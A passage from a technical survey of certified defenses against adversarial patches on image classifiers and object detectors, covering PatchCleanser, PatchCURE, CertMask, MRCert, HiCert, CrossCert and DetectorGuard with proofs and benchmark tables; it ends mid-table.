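In the attacked photograph, the first-round mask that produced the label "dog" has removed the patch. Adding a second mask only hides a little more of the dog, so the label should remain "dog" throughout, and the defense returns it. A first-round mask that produced "fox" has left some of the patch visible. One of the second masks covers the patch, and adding it should change the label to "dog", so the defense rejects "fox".

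The word "should" in these sentences depends on how well the classifier copes with masks. The certificate turns this into a condition that the defender can check. Let f be the ordinary classifier, x the clean image and y its correct label. Write each mask as a grid m that is 0 where the mask hides the image and 1 elsewhere. The condition is

f(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ) = y  for every pair of masks mᵢ and mⱼ

When i = j, the two masks coincide, so the condition also covers single masks. If the condition holds, PatchCleanser returns y for every attacked image x′ that the threat model allows.

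To prove this, let m* be a mask that contains the patch. The clean and attacked images differ only inside the patch, so they are identical once m* is applied:

x′ ⊙ m* = x ⊙ m*

So any prediction on the attacked image that uses m*, alone or with another mask, equals the prediction on the clean image with the same masks, which is y. This rules out a wrong answer in each of the three cases.

In case 1, all the one-mask predictions agree. The prediction under m* is one of them and equals y, so the shared label is y.

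In case 2, the model predicts the dissenting label with every second mask. One of those masks is m*, with which the model predicts y, so the dissenting label is y.

In case 3, the defense returns the most common label, which must be y. If it were not y, then m*, which gives y, would be one of the masks that gave a different label. All two-mask predictions for m* equal y, so m* would have passed the test and the defense would have returned y in case 2.

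The proof assumes nothing about the contents of the patch or the inner workings of f, so it applies to any classifier. To certify a labelled image, the defender makes the 666 predictions on the clean version and checks that they are all correct, without simulating any attack. If any prediction is wrong, the image is not certified, even if no attack would succeed. The check is also no use on an image that a patch has already caused the classifier to mislabel. Zhou and colleagues prove that such an image always fails the check if its clean original would have passed.

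Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes about 33 million predictions, or 38 to 40 hours according to Zhou and colleagues. In use, the defense needs only 36 predictions when they all agree, but an attacker who causes many disagreements could force it to make nearly all 666. Xiang and colleagues offer a faster second round, called challenger masking. It compares the current candidate mask with a challenger that gives a different label by applying both masks together. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger replaces the candidate; otherwise the challenger is discarded. A mask that covers the patch is never eliminated on a certified image, because every two-mask prediction that includes it is correct. The guarantee is therefore the same, and the total is at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. Clean accuracy is slightly lower, because a wrong label has to pass fewer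 tests.

### Results on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with three classifiers: a ResNet, a vision transformer, and ResMLP, which mixes information across the image with fully connected layers. Each pair of numbers in the table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy against one square patch anywhere in the image.

| Classifier | Undefended | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
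|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3% | 81.7% / 58.4% | 81.6% / 53.0% | 81.4% / 50.0% |
| Vision transformer | 84.8% | 84.1% / 66.4% | 83.9% / 62.1% | 83.8% / 59.0% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.6% / 58.4% | 79.4% / 53.8% | 79.3% / 50.7% |

The defense lowers each classifier's clean accuracy by about 1 percentage point or less. Against a 2% patch, the transformer reaches 62.1% certified accuracy, compared with 26.0% for PatchGuard and 38.3% for the best smoothed transformer. Some of the lead over PatchGuard comes from newer classifiers, but they can't explain all of it, because even the ResNet certified about twice as many images as PatchGuard.

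Clean accuracy falls so little because PatchCleanser can classify an unattacked image correctly even if the image fails the certification check. If a few first-round masks hide something important and cause wrong predictions, a wrong label can override the majority only if the prediction stays the same under every second mask. PatchCleanser classifies about 22% of test images correctly when they are clean but can't certify them against a 2% patch.

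Xiang and colleagues also tested PatchCleanser against an attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. Its accuracy was 77.2% when the attack used 100 optimization steps at one random location, and 69.9% with 200 steps and ten locations. The stronger attack reduced the undefended transformer's accuracy to 0%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%. The attack optimized its patches against the undefended classifier, so one designed against PatchCleanser would probably bring accuracy closer to the certified figure.

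Larger patches require larger masks. The transformer certified 46.1% of images against a 64 × 64 patch, which covers about 8% of the image, and 20.5% against a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter. Its clean accuracy was still above 80% in the second case. Each mask for the larger patch is 130 pixels wide, and a pair can hide almost two-thirds of the image.

Overestimating the patch size reduces the number of images that can be certified. If a defender prepares for a 64 × 64 patch and the actual patch is 32 × 32, the certificates are still valid, but they cover 46.1% of images instead of 62.1%. Underestimating the size is worse, because the patch may then extend beyond every mask.

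The patch's shape also matters, because a long thin rectangle can stick out of every square mask even when its area is the same as a small square's. Xiang and colleagues showed that every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, or 501 pixels, fits inside one of six shapes: 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5. For instance, a rectangle 10 pixels high can be at most 50 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12 × 83 shape. With masks for all six shapes, the transformer certified 49.8% of 500 test images, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only squares. The same proof covers several patches if each "mask" is a combination of squares, although the number of combinations grows quickly.

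The number of masks determines the speed. The default 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image, about 40 times as long as the undefended transformer. With four masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds and clean accuracy was still 82.7%, but certified accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 44.3% on the 5,000 images in this test. The four masks are each 128 pixels wide, and a pair can hide up to 63% of the image. *PatchCURE* (2023) and *CertMask* (2025) look for ways to mask with less computation.

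### Training on masked images

For an image to be certified, the classifier must label it correctly 666 times with up to 16% of the picture blank. Ordinary training does little to prepare it for this, so Xiang and colleagues trained their classifiers with Cutout, an existing technique that blanks out random squares in the training images. They used two squares of 128 × 128 pixels in each image. The table shows certified accuracy with and without Cutout, against a patch covering 2% of the image for ImageNet and Flowers-102 and 2.4% for the other datasets.

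| Dataset | ResNet, ordinary | ResNet, Cutout | Transformer, ordinary | Transformer, Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 41.6% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 61.0% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 39.4% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 18.8% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| SVHN (house-number digits) | 0.9% | 65.3% | 18.4% | 71.7% |

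Clean accuracy can be a poor guide to certified accuracy, as the results on digits show. With ordinary training, the defended ResNet classified 96.6% of clean digits correctly but could certify fewer than 1 in 100. This is probably because digits differ in small details, so an 8 with its left edge hidden may look like a 3. Training with Cutout raised certified accuracy to 65.3% without reducing clean accuracy.

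Certification also varies widely within ImageNet. The transformer certified every test image in some classes, including hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of images in others, including computer screens and Appenzeller dogs. Larger objects generally did better, since a mask can cover a small object completely. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) gives the same explanation for weak certificates on photographs that contain many small objects. But Xiang and colleagues found that size did not explain all the differences between classes. Similarity between classes probably matters too. African hunting dogs have distinctive blotches all over their bodies, while the Appenzeller looks much like several other Swiss mountain dogs in ImageNet.

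### Traffic signs

Traffic signs need to be recognized very reliably, but some classes differ only in a small central symbol. A 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign, for example, have the same shape, border and colours. Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser, a masking defense, to German traffic signs. Their dataset has 43 classes of sign, with 26,640 training images and 12,630 test images, and they evaluated a fixed random sample of 2,000 of the test images.

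They used two classifiers. One was a small five-layer convolutional network trained from scratch on 32 × 32 images. The other was a ResNet-50 with about 30 times as many parameters, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on signs at 128 × 128 pixels. The patch was 5 × 5 pixels for the small network and 20 × 20 for the ResNet, so the masks in the standard 6 × 6 grid are 9 and 38 pixels wide, respectively.

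With ordinary training, the small network let PatchCleanser certify only 1.7% of signs, even fewer than the ResNet's 4.8%. To find out why, Saxena and colleagues measured the small network's error under each mask separately. The error was about 3% for masks at the border of the image, but 50% to 59% for the four masks over the centre. Since one wrong prediction in 666 is enough to lose the certificate, these four masks prevented certification of almost every image, including all 651 speed-limit signs in the sample.

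Their remedy, mask-aware training, draws two of the defense's 36 masks for each training image, applies both, and trains the network to give the correct label. It draws one mask evenly from the whole set. Half the time it draws the other from the 16 masks in the interior of the grid, so the network often has to classify the sign with its centre hidden. The defense itself doesn't change, and its guarantee still holds because the proof applies to any classifier.

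| Classifier and training | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

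Mask-aware training raised certified accuracy by more than 50 points for both networks. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser made accuracy under the test attack slightly worse than no defense, because the masks caused more mistakes than they prevented. With mask-aware training, it improved accuracy under the same attack by 10.9 points for the small network and 5.0 for the ResNet.

Saxena and colleagues report that the new training lowers the defense's clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Someone deciding whether to install the defense would compare the ordinary ResNet, at 99.2%, with the retrained and defended one, at 93.7%. The share of signs misread when nobody is attacking then rises from 0.8% to 6.3%. This loss is much larger than on ImageNet, and it is serious for a driver-assistance system.

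The gain is measured against ordinary training without masks, so it looks larger than it would against PatchCleanser's default training, which includes Cutout. On house-number digits, which, like traffic signs, differ in small details, Cutout alone raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. It might have achieved much of the improvement on traffic signs too. The study shows that training on masked signs is essential, but not that the defense's own mask pairs or the extra attention to the centre work better than Cutout's random squares.

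It also doesn't show how many speed-limit signs the retrained networks can certify. The ResNet certified 60.0% of the sample, or 1,200 images, but the sample contains 1,349 signs of other kinds, so going by the total alone, the certified images could all be of those other signs. Retraining removed the high error under the central masks, which suggests that some speed-limit signs were certified too. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once and used only digital patches.

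### Vehicle types that differ in one small feature

The results on traffic signs suggest a similar difficulty for vehicles. This is an inference, though part of it follows directly from the certification condition.

Two photographs of the same model of car might be identical except that one shows a police car with a light bar on its roof. If a single mask can hide the light bar, the two masked images are identical, and any classifier, however it was trained, must give them the same label. That label is wrong for at least one of the cars, so PatchCleanser can certify at most one of the photographs. A second distinguishing feature, such as a badge on the door, isn't always enough, because the defense also applies masks in pairs, and one mask can hide the light bar while the other hides the badge.

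Real vehicle types usually differ in more than one or two places. A tanker and a cargo truck, for example, have different outlines along most of their length, and training on masked images could teach a classifier to use whatever part of the outline remains visible. If only one small feature distinguishes a type, PatchCleanser may only be able to certify a broader label. For example, it might guarantee "car" under every allowed patch, but not "police car".

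## PatchCURE and later work: speed, and certificates for images already attacked

PatchCleanser certifies far more images than PatchGuard but runs much more slowly. Xiang and colleagues designed *PatchCURE* (2024) to combine PatchGuard's small receptive fields with PatchCleanser's masks and let the user choose how much speed to give up.

### A local front end and a masking back end

The transformer tested in PatchCURE has 12 attention layers and works on a 14 × 14 grid of tokens. PatchCURE splits it after layer k. In the first k layers, tokens exchange information only within small groups, so a patch can corrupt only the groups it touches. The later layers work as usual. To classify an image, the defense runs the first k layers once, applies double masking to the resulting tokens instead of the pixels, and repeats only the later layers for each combination of masks.

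PatchCleanser's proof still holds when the masks cover tokens instead of pixels. The masks must be large enough to hide every token that a patch can corrupt, so that the later layers receive the same input from the clean and the attacked image.

The shape of the groups determines how large the masks must be. Each token covers 16 × 16 pixels. A 32-pixel patch can touch three groups if they are single columns of tokens, which is 42 of the 196 tokens. It can touch two groups if they are double columns (56 tokens), or four if they are blocks of 2 × 2 tokens (16 tokens). Small blocks limit the damage most, but they give each token the least information about the rest of the image.

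The table shows results on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, with speeds measured on one workstation graphics card.

| Defense | Local layers (k) | Images per second | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer | – | 191.7 | 83.7% | – |
| PatchCURE, double columns | 12 | 189.9 | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| PatchCURE, single columns | 12 | 182.0 | 76.3% | 47.1% |
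| PatchCURE, 2 × 2 blocks | 12 | 158.1 | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| PatchCURE, double columns | 9 | 58.4 | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| PatchCURE, double columns | 6 | 34.4 | 81.8% | 47.5% |
| PatchCURE, double columns | 0 | 19.7 | 82.2% | 47.8% |
| PatchCURE, single columns | 0 | 8.3 | 82.5% | 53.8% |
| PatchCURE, 2 × 2 blocks | 0 | 2.0 | 82.5% | 61.6% |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | – | 2.1 | 82.5% | 61.1% |
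| PatchCleanser, faster setting | – | 12.5 | 82.0% | 55.1% |
| Smoothed transformer, faster setting | – | 20.5 | 67.3% | 33.0% |
| PatchGuard | – | 177.4 | 54.6% | 26.0% |

With k = 12, only an averaging step and a simple linear classifier come after the masks, so repeating them adds almost no computation. This version runs at nearly the speed of the undefended transformer and certifies more images than any earlier defense except PatchCleanser. It lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the groups.

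Reducing k mostly recovers clean accuracy. With double columns, going from 12 local layers to none makes the defense almost ten times slower and raises clean accuracy by 3.9 points, but certified accuracy by only 3.6. The larger gains in certified accuracy come from using single columns and blocks at k = 0. No local layers remain at that setting, so the difference probably comes from the masks, which are smaller but more numerous. PatchCleanser is sometimes the better choice in this range. Its faster setting is quicker than PatchCURE with single columns at k = 0 and certifies slightly more images.

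For a camera that records 30 frames per second, the double-column version with k = 6 would just keep up on this graphics card, while PatchCleanser would fall far behind. Xiang and colleagues did not test the smaller processors found in vehicles, and they timed the defenses only on clean images. An attacker who forces a second round of masks would slow down the versions with a low k but hardly affect those with k = 12.

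Some of PatchCURE's lead over PatchGuard comes from better training. When Xiang and colleagues built PatchCURE on BagNet, with the same 17 × 17 receptive fields that PatchGuard uses, it reached 65.4% clean and 44.1% certified accuracy. But their BagNet classified 67.3% of images correctly without a defense, compared with 56.5% in the PatchGuard tests.

Certified accuracy falls more on images whose classification depends on small details. On house-number digits, the double-column version with k = 6 certified 33.8% of images against a 2% patch, while PatchCleanser's transformer had certified 71.7% against a slightly larger patch. A mask that spans the full height of the image can hide most of a narrow digit, which may explain the difference.

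### CertMask: one round of masks

*CertMask* (2025) proposes a different way to save computation. It drops PatchCleanser's second round and instead covers each possible patch location k times in a single round. (This k has nothing to do with PatchCURE's layers.)

Let the image be L pixels wide and high, the patch p pixels and the masks M pixels. A mask contains the whole patch if the patch's centre falls within a central square of the mask, M − p pixels across. To cover every location m times horizontally and n times vertically, neighbouring masks start (M − p)/m pixels apart in one direction and (M − p)/n in the other. Masks that run off one edge continue at the opposite edge. The number of masks is then

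N = ⌈mL / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈nL / (M − p)⌉,  with k = m × n

On ImageNet, against a 2% patch, reported certified accuracy rises from PatchCleanser's 62.1% to 75.5% with a transformer, and from 53.0% to 69.8% with a ResNet. On CIFAR-10, against a 2.4% patch, it rises from 89.1% to 96.4% with a transformer. Clean accuracy stays about the same.

CertMask's claim to be faster than PatchCleanser does not hold in its main experiment. With k = 3 × 2 = 6 and masks 48 pixels wide for a 32-pixel patch, the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, which is more than PatchCleanser's maximum of 666 predictions. CertMask reports no running times, but argues that its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks while PatchCleanser's grows with the square. That is an advantage only if both use a similar number of masks.

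The guarantee has a more serious problem. If all the predictions agree, CertMask returns their label. If they disagree and some class appears exactly k times, it returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the most common label. The idea is that the k masks covering the patch produce the true label, while all the other predictions are wrong.

An attacker does not have to make all the others wrong. Take a photograph of a car with 1,176 masks and k = 6. Six masks hide the whole patch, and those predictions are "car". The other 1,170 leave at least part of the patch visible, so the attacker can influence them. There are two ways to defeat the rule:

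- The patch changes exactly six of these predictions to "truck" and leaves the rest alone. "Truck" now appears exactly six times, so the defense returns it, although 1,170 predictions are "car".
- The patch changes 1,169 of them to "truck" and leaves one as "car". "Car" now appears seven times, no class appears exactly six times, and the majority label is "truck".

The proofs do not rule out either case. The four theorems in *CertMask* cover when a mask contains a patch and how many masks it takes to cover every location k times, but none shows that the rule returns the correct label. The second case may not require a special attack. Neighbouring masks are only about 5 pixels apart horizontally, so some masks hide all but a thin strip of the patch. If that strip is too small to fool the classifier, "car" appears more than six times and the rule returns the majority label.

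A different counting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose two vans are identical except for their signs, which read "ambulance" at the front and rear of one and "police" at the front and rear of the other. A single mask can hide only one sign, so a classifier can read the other and label both clean vans correctly under every mask. But covering the ambulance's front sign with a patch that reads "police" produces the same image as covering the police van's rear sign with a patch that reads "ambulance". Any defense must give these identical images the same label, which is wrong for at least one van. Double masking avoids a false guarantee because one of its mask pairs hides both signs, so at least one van fails the certification check.

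The certified figures in *CertMask* therefore do not establish certified recovery. They look more like figures for certified detection, which requires only that all the one-mask predictions be correct. In the PatchCURE tests, two certified-detection defenses, Minority Reports and ViP, certified about 74% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, close to CertMask's 75.5%.

### Why an attacked image gets no certificate

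PatchCleanser's check starts from a clean, labelled image, but the user of a deployed system would like to know whether the label for a live image is safe to use. The natural adaptation is to replace the missing true label with the classifier's own prediction. An image x then passes if

f(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ) = f(x)  for every pair of masks mᵢ and mⱼ

In their work on MRCert, Zhou and colleagues give a short proof that this check rejects the images for which it would be most useful. Suppose a clean image x passes, and a patch turns it into x′ with a different label, so f(x′) ≠ f(x). Some mask m* hides the whole patch, and under that mask the two images are identical. Therefore

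f(x′ ⊙ m*) = f(x ⊙ m*) = f(x) ≠ f(x′)

At least one masked prediction on x′ differs from f(x′), so x′ fails. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label for x′, because its guarantee for x covers x′. But the user can't distinguish x′ from an image that never had a guarantee.

An attacked image x′ might pass the check even if its clean original would have failed, but the certificate would still be valid. Passing guarantees that the defense returns the same label for every image that differs from x′ by a single allowed patch. The clean original is one of those images, so it would have received the same label, whether or not that label is correct.

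### MRCert: three masks and four

MRCert uses more masks when it finds signs of an attack. It tries these rules in order:

1. If every two-mask prediction agrees with the prediction on the unmasked image, return that label. Certify it if all the three-mask predictions agree too.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose prediction stays the same when any two more masks are added. Return its label. Certify it if the prediction also stays the same with any three more.
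3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose prediction stays the same when any two more are added, and return its label without a certificate.
4. If none of these succeeds, return the original prediction without a certificate.

The certificate in the second rule needs four masks because it must hold for every image that a further patch could produce from x′. Such an image can differ from the clean original in two places. One mask hides the first patch and another hides the second, which leaves two masks for testing whether the label is stable. If the certificate holds, any image that differs from x′ by one patch gets the same label as x′. The clean original is also one of these images, so it gets that label too.

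To test this, Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches they designed using the undefended classifier. MRCert and PatchCURE used the same split transformer.

| Defense on attacked images | 16-pixel patch: correct | 16-pixel patch: correct and certified | 32-pixel patch: correct | 32-pixel patch: correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 67.6% | 12.8% | 62.2% | 0% |
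| MRCert | 62.4% | 44.2% | 49.0% | 24.8% |

With 16-pixel patches, which cover only about 0.5% of the image, the undefended classifier was still correct on 14.6% of the images, and PatchCURE issued certificates only for these images. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for about 150 (35.1%) of the roughly 427 images that the undefended classifier misclassified. With 32-pixel patches, which cover 2% of the image, the undefended classifier misclassified every image.

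These figures depend on the attack. But if all the four-mask predictions on a clean image are correct, every attacked version of that image will receive a certificate. The next table gives the share of such images in the full ImageNet test set, with a voting defense based on image bands for comparison.

| Defense on clean images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16-pixel patch | Certified even after attack, 16-pixel patch | Certified, 32-pixel patch | Certified even after attack, 32-pixel patch |
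|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4–81.6% | 63.5% | impossible | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert keeps the high clean accuracy of masking and certifies more attacked images than voting does. However, it loses 14 points of ordinary certified accuracy against the larger patch and recovers fewer correct labels under attack than PatchCURE. Its guarantee for attacked images also requires the same condition as a certificate against two patches. PatchCURE could not meet this condition for any image when the patches were 48 pixels wide, so MRCert provides no guarantee for attacked images with patches that large.

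Computation is another obstacle, since trying every combination of up to four of PatchCleanser's 36 masks would require 66,711 predictions per image. MRCert reduces the work by masking the tokens of PatchCURE's split transformer, so it runs the first six layers only once per image. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images still took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That speed might be acceptable for analysing stored photographs but is too slow for a moving car.

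### Raising an alert instead

A simple form of certified detection, similar to Minority Reports, raises an alert whenever a masked prediction differs from the prediction on the whole image. If all the masked predictions on a clean image are correct, any patch that causes a wrong label also causes an alert, because the prediction with the patch masked is still correct and so differs from the wrong label.

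HiCert, from Zhou, Wei and colleagues' *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), extends this guarantee to images on which some masked predictions are wrong. It also raises an alert if a masked prediction matches the prediction for the whole image but has a confidence below a threshold τ. A clean image receives a certificate if each masked prediction is either correct or has a confidence below τ.

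To see why this works, suppose a patch changes the label to "truck". Under the mask that hides the patch, the prediction is the same as on the clean image. If that prediction is not "truck", the disagreement triggers an alert. If it is "truck", it was already wrong on the clean image, so its confidence is below τ and the second trigger applies.

The drawback is many false alerts. The table gives results for ImageNet and a 2% patch, with a classifier that is 82.5% accurate. The table also includes PatchGuard++, an earlier defense that ignores disagreements when the masked prediction has low confidence.

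| Alert rule | Certified accuracy | Alerts on correctly classified clean images | Accuracy on clean images without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 84.7% |
| Any disagreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 91.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 94.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 96.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 97.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 98.6% |

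At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every image that the classifier labels correctly, but it also raises an alert on almost half of them when there is no attack. At τ = 1, the guarantee would be complete, but the system would be useless because it would raise an alert on every image. Some of the extra alerts are helpful because they catch ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. A high threshold might be acceptable at a checkpoint where staff can inspect every flagged item.

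*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) guarantees for some images that an attacker cannot trigger an alert. It runs two recovery defenses side by side, a version of PatchCleanser and a voting defense based on image bands. It returns PatchCleanser's label, and raises an alert if the two labels differ or if PatchCleanser falls back on a majority vote. If both defenses certify the same label for a clean image, an attack cannot change either answer, so CrossCert returns the correct label without an alert. Zhou and colleagues call this an unwavering certificate.

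To make this possible, they changed PatchCleanser's second round to test every first-round mask instead of only those that disagree with the majority. On a certified image, the mask that hides the patch always passes the test, so the defense never reaches the majority vote that would trigger an alert.

Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, CrossCert gave an unwavering certificate to 39.5% of images. Its ordinary certified detection accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 74.0% for ViP, which raises an alert on any disagreement. CrossCert's voting defense, the weaker of its two, also causes false alerts. Its masking defense classifies 81.8% of clean images correctly, while a similar voting defense reached 71.4% in the MRCert tests. If these figures carry over, the two defenses must disagree on at least 10% of clean images, and every disagreement raises an alert.

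## DetectorGuard: the first patch certificate for object detectors

The defenses so far protect one label for a whole image. A 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues listed more than a dozen certified patch defenses for classifiers but only two for object detectors.

### Why a classifier's certificate does not carry over

Certifying a classifier only requires showing that it still predicts the right class. A detector outputs a list of boxes whose length and order can change from image to image, so there is no single prediction to certify. Non-maximum suppression makes certification harder still because it keeps only the most confident box in a cluster. A patch can remove a correct box without lowering its confidence, by giving a badly placed, overlapping box a higher one.

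In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of guarantees to this step, as well as to the box coordinates and the matching of boxes by overlap. They describe certified defenses for detectors as "still at an early stage". Their detector limits how much a change in the image can grow as it passes through most of the network, but they leave the layers that compute box coordinates unconstrained and offer no certificate.

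A detector also has to find objects in unknown positions. If a certified classifier were slid over the image to classify each window, its errors would add up. With Xiang and Mittal's settings, an image has 1,681 windows. A classifier that mistook background for an object in 1% of them would report about 17 false objects in an empty scene, and PatchGuard misclassified nearly half of ImageNet photographs.

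A patch can hide an object without touching it. Fast detectors process the whole image in one pass, so the score of each box can depend on pixels far outside it. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, put a 100 × 100 patch in the top-left corner of 416 × 416 images, using only images where it did not overlap any object of the class under attack. YOLOv2's AP, averaged over classes, fell from 76.0% to 55.4%, and its AP for trains and aeroplanes fell by almost 35 points. A white square or random noise in the same corner did not lower the AP. Lee and Kolter, in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019), used a printed patch to suppress virtually all of YOLOv3's detections, including those of distant objects.

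Small receptive fields would limit this influence, but YOLOv2 performed poorly on clean images when Saha and colleagues narrowed the filters in its later layers.

### Median smoothing and why it does not cover patches

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certificate of any kind for object detectors. It covers faint changes spread over the whole image. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary detector on each, and takes the median of each box coordinate. A median works better here than a mean because a few extreme outputs hardly move it.

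Let h_p(x) be the value below which a share p of the noisy outputs fall, so that h_0.5 is the median. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The size of an attack δ is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. If this is less than ε, then

h_a(x) ≤ h_0.5(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x),  with a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ)

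Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives a = 7.5% and b = 92.5%. If the left edge of a box falls below column 100 in 7.5% of the noisy copies and below column 112 in 92.5%, no allowed attack can move the median left edge outside columns 100 to 112. The procedure finds such a range for each of the four edges and checks that even the worst box within these ranges has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. It treats the label as a fifth number, which must be the same at both ends of its range.

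Smoothing requires 2,000 noisy copies of each image, and its bounds hold only with high probability. It also has to order the boxes consistently, because the median is meaningless if the first box contains a dog in one copy and a car in the next. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's AP from 48.7% to about 32%, and certified AP was only about 4%. An attack within the allowed size reduced recall by 1.1%, so the true robustness may be much higher than the certified level.

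A patch is far outside this threat model. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.36 uses up the whole allowance. A 32 × 32 patch has 3,072 colour values, and turning them all from black to white gives an L2 norm of about 55, roughly 150 times the limit. With ε = 55, a and b are effectively 0% and 100%. The formula then gives no information about the left edge, because its bounds are the lowest and highest values the detector could ever output. Restoring the original percentages would require noise with a standard deviation of about 38, which would completely hide the picture. Chiang and colleagues leave patches to future work and suggest borrowing from Levine and Feizi's band method.

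### How DetectorGuard works

Xiang and Mittal avoid certifying the detector at all. They run it alongside a robust classifier that has a simpler task, which is to mark where there is an object of any kind. DetectorGuard compares the two results:

1. An ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, produces its list of boxes.
2. BagNet, the network with small receptive fields from PatchGuard, turns the image into a 48 × 48 grid of cells. Each cell has a score for every object class and for "background", based on 33 × 33 pixels. Negative scores become zero.
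3. A window of 8 × 8 cells slides over the grid. At each position, the classifier combines the scores in the window into one score per class and adds these to every cell in the window.
4. Each cell keeps its highest score for any object class. If this exceeds a threshold, the cell counts as part of an object. The marked cells form the objectness map.
5. A matcher erases the marks inside every box from step 1. If a dense cluster of marks remains, DetectorGuard raises an alert and returns no boxes. Otherwise, it returns the ordinary detector's boxes unchanged.

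If a patch hides a pedestrian from YOLOv4, for example, YOLOv4 draws no box to erase the pedestrian's marks, so the remaining cluster of marks triggers the alert.

By design, DetectorGuard raises an alert for marks without a box but accepts a box without marks. On clean images, it therefore loses nothing when the robust classifier misses an object. Confusing a bicycle with a motorbike is also harmless, because the map contains no labels. The only harmful error is marking background as an object, and Xiang and Mittal set the threshold high enough to make this rare. They can therefore use a weak classifier without losing much clean performance.

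### The theorem and what it leaves out

To hide an object without triggering an alert, an attacker has to defeat both the detector and the map. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the detector completely, so it only has to show that the attacker cannot defeat the map.

By the same formula as for PatchGuard, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most ⌈(32 + 33 − 1) / 8⌉ = 8 cells in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 cells. No score can be negative, so the most an attacker can do to suppress an object is to set all the scores in those cells to zero. The certification procedure zeroes them in the clean image's grid, rebuilds the map, and looks for a dense cluster inside the object's true box. Any real patch leaves every score at least as high as in this worst case, so the real map keeps every mark in the worst-case map, and any extra marks don't break up a cluster.

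The object is certified if DetectorGuard finds it in the clean image and the cluster survives at every allowed patch location. The theorem then guarantees that under any allowed attack, DetectorGuard either returns a box covering at least part of the object or raises an alert.

The guarantee doesn't cover the label, so a patch may cause a pedestrian to be labeled as a bicycle. It also requires a box to overlap only part of the object, which can mean very little. The matcher erases marks inside any box, even one around a different object. If two pedestrians stand close together, the box around one might erase enough of the other's marks to prevent an alert. A patch could then hide the second pedestrian, and the result would still satisfy the theorem because the first pedestrian's box overlaps the second. This follows from the matching rule and could matter in crowds and rows of parked cars.

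DetectorGuard's certificate does not cover phantom objects either. If a patch makes the detector report a pedestrian on an empty road, the map has no marks there, and DetectorGuard accepts the box. Xiang and Mittal suggest rechecking each box with a second robust classifier and dropping those it labels "background", but they offer this only as an empirical defense. PatchDEMUX later bounded false reports for classifiers that give an image several labels.

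### Certified recall, false alerts and speed

Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard on PASCAL VOC (photographs with 20 object classes), COCO and KITTI (street scenes filmed from a car). The patch was 32 × 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, and they checked every patch location on 500 images per dataset. They also simulated a perfect detector that makes no mistakes on clean images. For YOLOv4, they measured certified recall and false alerts at a confidence cutoff where it finds 80% of objects in clean images (60% on COCO).

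| Dataset and detector | Certified, far-patch | Certified, close-patch | Certified, over-patch | AP without / with defense | Clean images with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOv4 | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 92.9% / 92.4% | 4.0% |
| VOC, perfect | 28.6% | 20.7% | 8.3% | 100% / 99.3% | 0.9% |
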